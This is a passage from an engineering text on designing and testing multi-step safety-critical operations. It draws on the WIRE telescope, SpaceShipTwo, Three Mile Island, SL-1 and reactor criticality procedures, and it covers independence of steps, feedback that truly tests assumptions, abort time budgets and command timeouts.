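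Leveson gives the same advice in terms of states, but the sentence on page 282 of *Engineering a Safer World* appears to contain an error. It contrasts having more than one way to make a change with having only one, yet both halves describe a change "from an unsafe to a safe state". The second half should almost certainly describe the reverse. Two pages later, she writes that a design should make it harder to operate unsafely than safely, and that a single keystroke should be enough to stop an unsafe action or leave an unsafe state. That advice would make little sense if the printed wording were correct.

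Making "make safe" this easy means that some false stops will happen, because a single keystroke can be accidental and a broken cable can look like a lost operator. For a launcher on the ground, a false stop usually does little harm. The advice is harder to apply when both states can kill, as with a rocket's flight termination system. The designer can't assume that "no command" is safe, and has to decide which state is safe in each phase of the operation.

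### The arithmetic of independence

Splitting an action protects against faults only to the extent that the steps fail independently. Suppose faults produce a false "arm" signal once in 1,000 uses and a false "fire" signal equally often. If these faults are independent, they coincide once in a million uses.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the faults trigger both signals. An electrical surge might do this, or a mistake in code that both functions share. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If *p* is the probability of a spurious signal and *β* is the share of faults that trigger both, the probability of getting both signals is approximately:

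P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the chance of a common-cause fault, and the second is the chance that two separate faults coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent steps.

The next table extends the calculation to a third step, assuming that a common cause triggers all the steps at once.

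| Share of faults with a common cause | Two steps, per million uses | Three steps, per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | About 11 | About 10 |
| 5% | About 51 | About 50 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third step makes an accidental launch a thousand times less likely if the steps are independent, but it makes almost no difference if even 1 per cent of faults have a common cause. Designers who already have two steps should therefore usually look for shared power supplies, chips, code and data before they add a third.

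Nobody knows *β* in advance. Engineers can use records of similar relays to estimate how often a relay sticks, but a common cause is often a design error that nobody has noticed. The two accidents below began with such an error, the first in a circuit and the second in an assumption about a pilot.

### WIRE: one transient, both signals

NASA launched the Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE), a small space telescope, on 4 March 1999. Frozen hydrogen kept the instrument cold, and explosive devices were to eject its protective cover when operators were ready. An electronics box controlled these devices through separate "arm" and "fire" signals, so switching on the box should have been harmless.

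According to NASA's *WIRE Mishap Investigation Board Report* (1999), the same programmable chip controlled both the arming and firing circuits. For a short time after power came on, the chip was not guaranteed to follow its programmed logic. The designers had included a reset to force the circuit into a safe state, but it needed pulses from a clock that had not yet started. For several milliseconds the chip's outputs were uncontrolled and nothing blocked them from the circuits that drove the explosive devices, which was long enough to eject the cover.

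The board concluded that the cover had most likely come off when the box was switched on. Ground controllers sent four commands about a second apart: switch on side A of the box, switch on side B, arm, and open a hydrogen vent. In the telemetry, the spacecraft's rotation rose sharply about a second and a half before the "arm" command registered. The board found no movement that it could identify directly as the cover leaving, so it relied on this timing and other evidence.

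Without its cover, the instrument absorbed heat from the Sun and the Earth. The hydrogen turned to gas and escaped, spinning the spacecraft up to 60 revolutions per minute. The hydrogen supply, meant to last four months, was gone within 36 hours, which ended the scientific mission.

NASA found no evidence that any component had failed. A backup chip of the same design would probably have behaved the same way at power-up. In the formula above, *β* was close to 1 for this kind of fault, so separating arming from firing gave almost no protection. The chip's behaviour also depended on how long it had been without power, so a test run soon after an earlier one could give a misleadingly good result.

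Testing did not reveal the problem. In the laboratory, engineers powered the box from a supply whose voltage took 150 to 200 milliseconds to rise, which masked a transient lasting about 2 milliseconds, whereas in flight a relay connected the battery almost at once. During testing on the spacecraft, a device that simulated the explosives registered an event at power-up, but the team blamed it on the device being too sensitive. Nobody ran a complete test with live explosives in the flight configuration, and the box's design had no peer review.

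The board recommended considering independent inhibits for mission-critical events, so that one action would remove the inhibit and another would fire the device. On WIRE, this would have required a switch outside the chip that stayed open until the chip had started properly. The board also advised engineers to test how electronics behave when power comes on, particularly where the result is irreversible.

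WIRE's commands were also only a second apart, which realistically gave no one on the ground time to check the response to one before sending the next. Longer intervals would not have kept the cover on, because switching on the box was enough to eject it, but catching a less sudden fault would have required them.

### SpaceShipTwo: when unlocking was enough

The spaceplane SpaceShipTwo had a tail assembly, which its builders called the feather, that rotated upwards to slow and stabilise it during re-entry. A pilot first moved one handle to unlock the feather and then pulled another to extend it. The second handle would not move until the first was in the unlocked position, so in principle the feather could move only after two separate actions.

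During a test flight on 31 October 2014, the copilot released the locks at just over 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of the planned 1.4. Neither pilot pulled the second handle. The tail began to move about 1.1 seconds after the locks opened, and the vehicle started to break up about a second and a half later. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

The US National Transportation Safety Board explains the mechanism in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015). Close to the speed of sound, air pushed SpaceShipTwo's tail upwards with more force than its actuators could resist, so only the locks could hold it down. At 1.4 times the speed of sound, air pushed the tail downwards, and the actuators could hold it without the locks. SpaceShipTwo therefore had two barriers at the higher speed but only the locks near the speed of sound, which is when the copilot released them.

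The early unlocking step let the crew find out whether the locks were jammed before reaching 1.8 times the speed of sound, while they could still shut down the motor and return without using the feather. But it also created a new way to destroy the vehicle, because the pilot could unlock too soon.

When the builder, Scaled Composites, analysed the risk that the tail would move without a command, it assumed that the crew would unlock the tail at the right time. The tail could then move only if both the left and right actuation systems failed, and the risk of that met the company's limit of one in a million. If a copilot unlocked the tail too early on even one flight in 1,000, and this usually destroyed the vehicle, the real risk would be close to one in 1,000. Having two actuators would not reduce that risk, because the air can overpower both.

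Scaled's former chief aerodynamicist told investigators that a pilot would not unlock the feather unknowingly, because moving the handle around a stop took some force. That protects well against accidental movement, but the copilot moved the handle deliberately at the wrong time. Scaled also had some reason to trust its training, since one or both of the pilots had trained in the simulator 34 times for this flight, and the records of the full rehearsals contain no case of unlocking too early. But Scaled relied on training alone to prevent that mistake, and the NTSB points out that safety engineers generally rank training and procedures below design changes, safety devices and warnings.

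On an earlier powered flight, the unlocked tail had moved by about 0.8 degrees for less than a second because the forces on it briefly exceeded what the actuators could hold. The crew had unlocked it at a suitable speed, and it moved later, as the vehicle slowed down during a deliberately demanding test. Even so, the movement was a warning that the actuators were not a dependable second barrier.

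The NTSB gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could be catastrophic. It attributed the early unlocking to time pressure and to vibration and loads that the copilot had not recently experienced. According to SpaceNews, board member Robert Sumwalt asked at the hearing why "a single point human failure" would be acceptable when a single point of failure in a mechanical system would not be.

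collectSPACE (2015) reported that after the accident the programme introduced a change to stop pilots from unlocking the feather at the wrong time, along with new training and procedures. Checking the speed before allowing the locks to open would be one way to do this, but the check must also satisfy the path criterion. If the speed sensor failed and the locks stayed closed, the crew could not use the feather for re-entry. That would be acceptable only if the crew found out early enough to shut down the motor, or had an override that required two independent actions.

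### Testing the wrong sequences

Testers have to give the launcher sequences that it should reject, because a test of arm, aim and fire in the correct order shows that it can launch but not whether a single command or fault can launch it. They can start by skipping, repeating, reordering and delaying each command.

| Change | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Arm, fire | No launch, and the operator sees that aiming is missing |
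| Repeat | Arm, aim, fire, fire | Only one missile leaves |
| Reorder | Aim, arm, fire | No launch |
| Delay | Arm, aim, wait until the target data are old, fire | No launch until the operator aims again |

With only four commands, including "make safe", a computer can try every short sequence. There are 64 possible sequences of three commands, and under the rules given earlier only one of them should launch a missile. Of the 256 sequences of four commands, 11 launch one if all the prerequisite checks pass. Four of these begin with arm, aim and fire, so the last command comes too late to matter. The other seven contain one superfluous command. In one of them, arm, fire, aim, fire, the operator tries to fire before aiming, and the designers should decide whether the launcher ought to ignore the early fire command and continue. If any command out of order returned the launcher to Safe, that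 sequence would not launch a missile.

Testers should also disconnect each input in each state, to check that "fire" stops working and "make safe" still works. They should cut and restore the power in every state, using the same kind of switch as the real system. NASA's WIRE board recommended putting significant effort into testing for abnormal behaviour, especially at power-up, as well as for correct operation. The Department of Defense handbook lists fault insertion, in which testers deliberately introduce a failure, among its software safety tests. It also calls for go/no-go criteria and emergency back-out procedures before testing begins, which matter here because some of these tests are attempts to make the system do something dangerous.

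Simulators are useful for this only if they reproduce the consequences of a wrong command. SpaceShipTwo's simulator did not model the tail moving by itself once unlocked, so a pilot could have unlocked it at 0.8 times the speed of sound and continued the flight with the tail still in place.

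## Testing assumptions between one step and the next

A launcher that rejects commands sent out of order will still fire at the wrong aircraft if the operator targets it and sends the commands in the right order. To catch that error, the operator has to learn something between steps. A designer can allow for this by treating each step as a small experiment. The controller predicts the result of the step, takes it, and continues only if the observed result matches the prediction.

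Suppose an operator is filling a tank that must not overflow. The operator opens the inlet valve for 30 seconds and expects the level to rise by 6 centimetres, give or take 1. If it does, the operator's assumptions about the valve, the flow and the tank have passed a test together. If the level does not move, the valve may be stuck, the liquid may be going somewhere else, or the gauge may be broken. If it rises by 12 centimetres, a second valve may be open. In either case, the operator finds out that something is wrong while the tank is still mostly empty, even without knowing the cause.

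The operator or designer should set a value, a tolerance and a deadline for the prediction before the step. Someone who sees a rise of 9 centimetres before deciding what to expect can easily find a reason to accept it. The Shuttle's thrust check met this standard, since the required thrust and the time allowed were in the computers before the engines started.

Some experiments are too dangerous to run on the real process. Leveson expects operators who lack information to experiment anyway, so she recommends giving them a safe way to test their ideas instead of simply forbidding experiments. She also warns that a simulation or planning tool must not rest on the same false assumptions that caused the problem. SpaceShipTwo's simulator did rest on such assumptions.

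### What makes feedback a test

Feedback tests an assumption if it measures the process rather than the command, arrives before the next step, and would look different if the assumption were false. An indicator at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, measured the command, so it could not show whether the process had followed it.

On 28 March 1979, the pressure in a reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on the website of a local citizens' group, it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and another outlet. The operators could have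 stopped the flow through the relief valve by closing a backup valve if they had known the relief valve was open.

The President's Commission on the accident found that the station had added a control room light for this valve after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but that the light showed only whether a signal had been sent to close it. The station had identified the right assumption to test, but the light could not test it because it looked the same whether or not the valve had closed.

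A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose the valve sticks open 2 per cent of the time when it should close. After looking at the light, an operator should still put the chance of an open valve at 2 per cent. Now suppose there is also a sensor that is quiet 99 per cent of the time when the valve is closed and only 1 per cent of the time when it is open. A quiet reading lowers the chance of an open valve to about 1 in 5,000, and a noisy one raises it to about 67 per cent. A noisy reading therefore has about a one in three chance of being a false alarm, but closing a backup valve is an easy precaution.

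The operators at Three Mile Island could also read the temperature of the pipe downstream of the valve. It was high, as expected with steam flowing through. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe had already been hot before the accident, and the operators blamed the leak. The reading measured the process itself and came early enough, but it failed as a test because a leaking valve and a stuck-open valve gave readings too similar to tell apart without a more careful comparison.

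A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, where a different measurement revealed the problem. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the shift supervisor learned after 23 minutes that pressure was rising in the building around the reactor. He concluded that steam was escaping into it, worked out where from, and ordered the backup valve closed. This account is a blog post based on an older source, so its details deserve some caution. But it illustrates how an indirect measurement, though slow in this case, can be a much better test than a light labelled with the valve's name.

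Engineers soon had a faster one. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities, had already been listening for leaks in valves to help plan maintenance. After the accident it extended the work to valves that were fully open. Steam rushing through a valve makes a noise that sensors on the outside of the valve or its pipe can detect. For EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), engineers tested six types of valve and found that an open valve was 100 to 1,000 times louder than a closed one. They also recorded the background noise in two nuclear plants to confirm that a closed valve is quiet in a working plant. In one test inside a plant, the instruments showed at once that a valve had not shut completely.

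The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *References and Guidance* lists a regulation on direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves. Distinguishing a device's actual state from the command sent to it is useful in any sequence of steps. For each light or message on a display, a designer can ask which physical event would change it. If the only answer is "the operator pressed the button", the light or message is an acknowledgement and can confirm only that the command went out.

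Instruments can also fail in ways that spoil a test, as several of Leveson's examples show. One nuclear plant replaced an analogue alarm display with a digital one that did the same job. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, but the new one's froze, so operators kept looking at old information that seemed current. A moving clock or a regular test signal would have made the failure easier to notice.

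In another of her examples, an engine broke away from the wing of a DC-10 airliner and cut the cables and hydraulic lines that controlled the wing's front flaps. The same damage disabled warnings that might have helped the crew save the aircraft. The instrument that checks a step should therefore not share power, wiring or software with the equipment that carries it out. Independent checks have worked at NORAD, the North American air defence command, where computers several times indicated a nuclear attack on the United States. Staff contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the sensors were working and had detected no missiles.

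### Missing, late and suspiciously early responses

Software detects that an expected response is missing only if its specification includes that case, whereas a person may eventually wonder why the response has not come. Jaffe and Leveson describe a furnace at a steel plant that workers restarted after repairs. The power supply of its digital thermometer burned out as it was switched on, and from then on the thermometer read zero degrees. The computer was starting a cold furnace, so it ordered full power. The furnace should have reached its operating temperature within an hour. The computer never detected that the readings were not rising, and after four hours the furnace had burned itself out.

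A range check might not have helped, because zero is a believable temperature for a cold furnace. The reading became unbelievable only when it stayed at zero under full power. If the software had required a rise of, say, 50 degrees in the first ten minutes, it could have shut off the gas 3 hours and 50 minutes before the furnace was ruined.

Jaffe and Leveson turn this into a general rule for any command that should produce a detectable response. The normal response has to arrive within a window:

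t(command) + δ < t(response) < t(command) + d

Here *d* is the longest time the response should take, and *δ* is the shortest time in which a response to this command is credible. The specification needs separate requirements for a response inside the window, a window that passes without a response, and a response with an unreasonable value. The table applies the rule to the generic launcher, assuming its arming relay takes 20 to 200 milliseconds to move.

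| Response to "arm" | Possible explanation | Reasonable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "Armed" after 80 milliseconds | The relay has moved | Allow aiming |
| No response within 200 milliseconds | The relay, the sensor or the connection has failed | Send "make safe" and alert the operator |
| "Armed" after 900 milliseconds | The relay is sticking, or the message was delayed | Confirm that the weapon is safe again, then investigate |
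| "Armed" after 1 millisecond | The sensor is stuck, or the message answers an earlier command | Do not count it as confirmation |
| "Armed" with no command | A fault has armed the weapon, or the sensor is wrong | Send "make safe" and alert the operator |

Designers are probably most likely to overlook a response that comes too early, because it looks like success. Jaffe and Leveson suspect that such a response is a coincidence. They suggest a handshake, in which the response carries a value that identifies the command it answers. If the launcher numbers its commands and the relay's controller repeats the number, the launcher can't mistake an old message for a new one.

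When a response arrives late, the software may already have acted as if none would come. Jaffe and Leveson point out that it may then have to take corrective action. In the launcher, for example, the software may receive the message "armed" after it has sent "make safe". The message could describe the relay's position before or after the "make safe" command, so the software should read the position again.

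Evidence can also go out of date. Jaffe and Leveson argue that few inputs stay valid forever, and that a specification should give each one an age limit. Interruptions are especially risky. At a chemical plant, a computer was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed a reactor when staff took it offline to change its software. After they restarted it, the computer continued from the old count, and the reactor received too much material. The software was written as if nothing could happen while it was off. After any break in a sequence, the controller should measure the process again before continuing.

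Finally, a surprising reading has to reach someone who can investigate it, because it may show that an assumption is false. According to Jaffe and Leveson, scientists missed the hole in the ozone layer over the South Pole for six years because a computer treated the extreme readings as errors and suppressed them.

### Bringing a reactor to criticality

Starting a nuclear reactor is a clear example of testing between steps, because operators can predict each result as a number. A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and continues at a constant level if k is exactly 1, when the reactor is called *critical*. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them raises k.

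Operators need a signal while k is still below 1, and a small neutron source in the reactor provides it. Suppose the source emits S neutrons per generation. They produce Sk neutrons in the next generation, Sk² in the one after, and so on. The steady total is:

S + Sk + Sk² + … = S / (1 − k)

The reactor therefore multiplies the source by M = 1/(1 − k). M is 10 at k = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. A plot of M makes it hard to tell where the curve will become infinite. The inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k and falls to zero at the critical point. If each step raises k by about the same amount, 1/M falls in a straight line, and the operator can extend the line to zero to predict where the reactor will become critical.

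Operators do not have to know k to do this. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, uses the ratio of two count rates from a neutron detector:

1/M = CR₀ / CR

CR₀ is the count rate before the first step, and CR is the present count rate. Because the count rate is proportional to 1/(1 − k), the ratio CR₀/CR equals (1 − k)/(1 − k₀), where k₀ is the value of k at the start. The ratio starts at 1 instead of 1 − k₀, but like 1 − k, it reaches zero when k = 1.

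DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from the same handbook, works through an example in which an operator withdraws the rods 2 inches (5 centimetres) at a time. The handbook plots all the points and predicts that the reactor will become critical at about 13 inches. The last column below adds what an operator would have predicted at each stage by drawing a line through the two latest points.

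| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | 1/M | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | None yet |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

The first prediction puts the critical point about 9 inches too far out, so an operator who trusted it and withdrew the rods to 20 inches would have gone far past critical. From the second step onwards, the predictions agree to within a third of an inch, so the operator has good reason to trust them. But another 2-inch step from 12 inches would take the reactor past critical, so the operator has to use smaller steps near the end.

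Each reading is valid only after the count rate has settled. The handbook gives a typical time of one to two minutes, and longer close to criticality, because the series above takes more generations of neutrons to approach its steady total as k rises. Getting within 10 per cent of that total takes about 22 generations at k = 0.90, but about 229 at k = 0.99. An operator who reads the detector too soon gets a count that is too low and a value of 1/M that is too high, which makes the critical point look further away than it is. This error is on the unsafe side, and it gets worse as the reactor gets closer to critical.

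Before withdrawing any rods, the operator also calculates the rod position at which the reactor should become critical, which *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* describes as an added margin of safety. A large difference between that position and the one predicted by the 1/M plot is a reason to stop, even if the plot is smooth.

### When the reading is wrong by 0.010

Suppose that 1/M, measured as 1 − k, falls from 0.100 to 0.075 after one step. The operator expects the next step of the same size to lower it by another 0.025, to 0.050, and expects the reactor to become critical two steps after that. But the reading after the next step is 0.040.

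The reactor is still safely below critical, but this small difference matters for the next step. The last step lowered 1/M by 0.035, to 0.040, and at that rate the reactor will reach critical in about 1.1 more steps (0.040 ÷ 0.035). It could reach it sooner, because the effect of a step has grown from 0.025 to 0.035. If it grows again to 0.045, the next full step will take k to 1.005, just above critical.

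So the operator stops to find out why. There are several possible explanations:

- **The operator took the previous reading too early.** If its true value was 0.070, both steps lowered 1/M by 0.030, and the critical point is 1.3 steps away.
- **The rods have reached a part of the core where each inch matters more.** The operator can compare the result with the rods' calibration curve.
- **The cooling water contains less boron than the operator believes.** Boron absorbs neutrons, and a water sample can settle the question.
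- **The detector is faulty.** A second detector should then give a different value.

The operator can also put the rods back one step and wait. The earlier reading was sound if 1/M returns to 0.075, but not if it settles at 0.070. This works because the step is still reversible, which is a strong reason to make the surprising measurement early.

The tolerance should reflect how much a discrepancy changes the next decision. Here, the 0.010 difference between 0.040 and the prediction nearly halves the distance to the critical point. Before withdrawing the rods again, the operator needs an explanation for the difference and a new prediction that takes it into account.

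### SL-1: one movement with no pause

The accident at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, shows what can happen when a critical action is done without pauses. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the control rods to their drive mechanisms while the reactor was shut down. The job required them to lift the central rod by about 4 inches (10 centimetres). Investigators concluded that someone lifted it by hand about 20 inches (50 centimetres) in one continuous movement, but they never established why. Power surged within milliseconds, the water in the reactor exploded into steam, and all three men died.

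The surge was so fast because the reaction could sustain itself without delayed neutrons. More than 99 per cent of neutrons emerge almost immediately when an atom splits, but some, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge seconds or even a minute later. As long as the reactor needs these delayed neutrons to stay critical, its power changes slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If k exceeds 1 by more than about the delayed share, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and power can multiply many times in a few milliseconds.

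Watching a detector would not have saved the crew once the rod had gone that far, because nobody can react in a few milliseconds. They would have needed a reading before the rod rose too far, and a reason to stop. They were not trying to start the reactor, so they had no reason to plot 1/M either. A procedure of "lift 4 inches" is a small step only if something prevents it from becoming a large one. A mechanical stop could have prevented that, as could a core in which no single rod could make the reactor critical.

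### Choosing the size of a step

The possible error in a prediction limits how large the next step can safely be. Experimenters who bring nuclear assemblies to criticality commonly limit each step, as a rule of thumb, to half the predicted distance to the critical point. The step then stops short of the critical point as long as the true distance is more than half the predicted one.

In the table of rod positions, the first prediction left 20 inches to go. Moving half that distance would have taken the rods to 12 inches, about an inch short of critical, and moving three-quarters of it would have taken them to 17 inches, well past critical. The rule of going halfway barely works here, which suggests taking a few small steps before relying on any prediction. At 10 inches, with 3.3 inches to go, the rule would allow a step of about 1.7 inches, slightly less than the one DOE uses in its example.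 For the reading of 0.040, it would allow just over half a step, but the effect may still be growing, which is a reason to take less.

Steps that are too small have their own problem, which is that random variation hides their effect. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of the number counted, so a detector that registers 100 neutrons in a second will often register 90 or 110 in the next. Suppose the operator wants the change from one step to stand out from this noise by a factor of three. If *r* is the count rate per second and *f* is the fraction by which the step increases it, the time needed to count before and after the step is, for small changes, about:

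T ≈ 18 / (r × f²) seconds each

At 100 counts per second, detecting a step that raises the rate by 10 per cent takes counts of about 18 seconds. A step that raises it by 2 per cent needs 450 seconds (7.5 minutes). Replacing one larger step with five smaller ones therefore requires five times as many measurements, each 25 times as long, which multiplies the total counting time by 125. The operator could save time by testing several small steps together, but would then be relying on one test for all of them.

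Waiting between steps can itself be a risk, as with an armed weapon or a rocket leaving its corridor. Very small steps may also be less safe than they look if the operator gets used to readings that never seem to change. In a reactor, noise becomes somewhat less of a problem near criticality because the count rate rises. At 500 counts per second, the 10 per cent step needs less than 4 seconds of counting, so most of the time is spent waiting for the neutron population to settle.

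Each step has to be large enough to produce a clear signal and small enough that the worst plausible response stays within the safe region. When no step size meets both conditions, the designer needs a more sensitive instrument, a wider safety margin or a different test, because smaller steps would only weaken the signal.

Other actions cannot produce a gradual signal. The neutron count rises well before a reactor becomes critical, but a missile's igniter either lights or doesn't. Engineers can test the igniter's wiring by passing a current far too weak to light it and measuring the resistance, but this doesn't test the propellant.

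## Cancelling, aborting and compensating in time

An operator who discovers an error between steps needs a way to respond, and the options narrow as the wrong command takes effect. Before the equipment carries out the command, the operator can *cancel* it, and the process never changes. Once the process has changed, the operator may be able to *reverse* the effect and restore the earlier state. If that is impossible, the operator can only take a *compensating action*, which limits the harm or offsets part of it.

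Suppose an operator has programmed a valve to let acid into the wrong tank at 2 p.m. At 1:50, the operator can delete the command. At 2:01, if the tank was empty, they can close the valve and pump the acid back. If the tank already held a finished product, the acid has mixed with it, and neutralising the acid may save the tank but not the product.

An *abort* stops a sequence that has begun and brings the process to a safe state. It may need all three methods at once, because some commands are still waiting while others have already had an effect.

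### What each way back depends on

A cancel command can fail even if it arrives before the action it is meant to stop. Leveson uses the term *latency* for the interval before an output during which new information can no longer change it. Designers can shorten this interval but cannot remove it. If the launcher's software last checks for "make safe" 50 milliseconds before it sends the ignition signal, a "make safe" command that arrives 20 milliseconds before the signal has no effect.

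A display that reads "cancelled" after the missile has left would mislead the operator. The software should report whether it cancelled the command, received the cancellation too late, or can't determine which. If the missile has left, the operator can then move straight to a compensating action.

An effect can be reversed only if there is a route back from the present state. Jaffe and Leveson suggest checking whether the system can still reach the states in which it can produce a given output. If it can't, that output will never occur again. Designers may want this for "fire" after a fault, but it would be disastrous for "make safe". Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, lists reversible behaviour and the reachability of safe states among the properties to check. She adds that few rules of this kind hold for every system, so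 analysts also need to know the application.

Compensating usually requires the most information, because the right action depends on what the wrong one did. An operator who adds too much neutraliser to the acid has made a second error, and someone who destroys a missile in flight needs to know where the debris will fall. Designers should therefore analyse a compensating action as another critical command, and prepare as much of it as possible in advance, because the operator has the least time when it is needed.

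### The time condition

An abort is usable only if the controller can complete it before the damage occurs:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(command) + t(effect) < t(damage)

Response time starts when the error begins to affect the process. The controller has to notice the error, decide what to do and send the command, and then the equipment has to act on it. Listing these stages separately shows where the time is spent. NASA's rule on responding to abnormal conditions in time sets the same deadline.

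Suppose a second valve has opened by mistake and the level in a tank is rising by 0.4 centimetres a second. The gauge updates every 30 seconds, and the operator may need another 10 seconds to notice the new reading. The operator then takes 30 seconds to work out what is wrong and 5 seconds to order a main valve closed. That valve takes 15 seconds to shut. The table gives the time budget for a tank with 60 centimetres of space left, for one with 30 centimetres left, and for the fuller tank with an alarm that sounds within 5 seconds.

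| Stage | 60 cm left | 30 cm left | 30 cm left, with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 40 s | 40 s | 5 s |
| Decide | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Command | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Take effect | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| **Total** | **90 s** | **90 s** | **55 s** |
| Time until overflow | 150 s | 75 s | 75 s |
| **Margin** | **60 s** | **−15 s** | **20 s** |

The same operator with the same valve can save the emptier tank but not the fuller one. The level rises 36 centimetres in 90 seconds, so without an alarm this abort works only while at least 36 centimetres remain. That is a natural point for the last routine check, because the operator can't act in time on anything discovered later.

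The designer can also gain time by halving the flow, which doubles the time until overflow, or by writing a rule to close the main valve whenever the alarm sounds, which removes most of the 30 seconds of thinking. A faster valve would help less, since even an instant one would save only 15 seconds.

A time budget based on averages looks safer than it is. If the total in the last column averages 55 seconds with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and is normally distributed, it will exceed 75 seconds about 9 per cent of the time. Designers should use the slowest plausible time for each stage, allowing for an operator who is busy with something else.

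Procedure writers face the same problem. In *Generating Procedures and Recovery Sequences*, Heymann, Degani and Barshi describe an emergency procedure as a race against time, with windows in which a crew can still act. In one example, the crew has 15 seconds before an engine shuts down automatically. They also warn that when a crew carries out several procedures at once, an action in one can block an action in another. A time budget that is long enough for one emergency may therefore be too short when two happen together.

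DOE's *Time-dependent action steps* (1992), a sample from a guide for procedure writers, gives a sequence that must be finished within 20 minutes. The operator first calculates the finishing time and writes it down, and the 20 minutes start only with the next step. This is a useful habit because an operator who works out the deadline later has already used some of the time and may be tempted to estimate it generously.

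### Sequences that stop halfway

An operator may arm the launcher and then turn to something else. The weapon is now live and the reasons for arming it are getting older, even though no one has made an error. If faults would launch an armed weapon on average once in 100,000 armed hours, leaving it armed for an hour adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accidental launch. Limiting the armed time to one minute reduces that risk to about 1 in 6 million.

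The limit also has to leave time for proper checks. If careful aiming takes up to 40 seconds, a 30-second limit would interrupt conscientious operators and encourage them to hurry. A 60-second limit would give them some margin.

"Make safe if the operator does nothing for 60 seconds" still isn't a complete rule. Jaffe and Leveson point out that a period without input needs a definite starting point, or the software could start counting at any moment and produce the output over and over. A better version is:

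make safe if no "aim" arrives between t(armed) and t(armed) + 60 seconds

Here t(armed) is the time when a sensor confirms that the weapon is armed. The criteria that Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues published in 1991 help designers find gaps like this one. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Lutz's plain-English version, rephrases them as questions. The next table applies several of these questions to a launcher that is armed but not yet aimed.

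| Question, paraphrased | A possible answer for the launcher |
|---|---|
| How long is the timeout, and when does the count begin? | 60 seconds from the sensor's confirmation |
| When is it too late for new input to change the result? | 0.1 seconds before the limit. The software rejects a later "aim" and tells the operator. |
| What happens if input arrives when it shouldn't? | "Aim" has no effect once the weapon is safe |
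| How long do the data stay valid? | Target data expire after 5 seconds |
| Can input from before a restart affect what happens after it? | No. The operator has to arm the weapon again. |
| Does recovery include enough delay? | The operator cannot rearm until the relay has been open for 2 seconds |
| Does every hazardous state lead to a low-risk one? | "Make safe" and the timeout both lead to Safe |

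The question about delay is meant to prevent a system from switching rapidly back and forth. If an abort closes a valve at a level of 90 centimetres and the software reopens it at 89, the level will reach 90 again almost at once.

Leveson reports that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported the usefulness of the original 26 criteria. She and her colleagues later extended the list to about 60. Engineers told them that the criteria found important flaws but were hard to apply as a checklist. This is the developers' own account, and it gives no figures for how many of these flaws other methods would have missed.

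Automatic cancellation suits a launcher on the ground, but not a rocket's flight termination system, which has to stay armed in flight. When the time runs out, the software should keep that system armed and alert the controllers if they are expected to act.

### The door that closed hours later

Something can also block a command halfway through, as happened with the B-1A bomber's weapons bay door. Leveson writes that the door killed the mechanic who was working on it. In an earlier account, Jaffe and Leveson mention no death and describe the cause more cautiously, as perhaps a missing limit on the age of the command. They also state that nobody had considered the situation when defining the requirements.

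The person in the cockpit probably had no reason to cancel the command. The door had not moved, so the command seemed to have failed, although the computer was still holding it. A message such as "door blocked, command still active" would have made cancelling an obvious choice. The engineers' solution, a time limit on all commands, works even if nobody reads a message.

With a limit of 15 seconds, a mechanic who removes the block 10 seconds after the command is still in danger. A safer rule would cancel any waiting command as soon as the software detects the block and require a new command after the block is gone, so that removing a safety device never completes an action that someone else began.

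A time limit on all commands would also be too broad for the launcher. If the arming relay sticks for 20 seconds and the "make safe" command expires after 15, the weapon stays live. Commands that increase a hazard should expire, but commands that reduce it should usually stay active until a sensor confirms the safe state.

Some systems attach a time limit to the information. Jaffe and Leveson mention MARS, a fault-tolerant computer system that gives every message a validity time and discards the message when that time has passed. This prevents a delayed message from looking new, if the computers agree on the time.

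### When to tell the operator

If part of a sequence cannot be carried out within its time limit, Leveson wants the system either to tell the operator about the delay or to cancel the whole sequence and report the cancellation. But she warns that interrupting a busy pilot with many messages that may not be critical could also be dangerous. She leaves designers to decide case by case when a sequence can be interrupted and when to tell the pilot.

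Not alerting the operator is also risky. Leveson notes that some automated systems handle failures so smoothly that their operators don't learn of them until they have to take over, and may then be unprepared. For a launcher on an aircraft, a reasonable compromise is to interrupt the pilot only when a false belief could soon cause harm.

| Event | What the pilot sees or hears |
|---|---|
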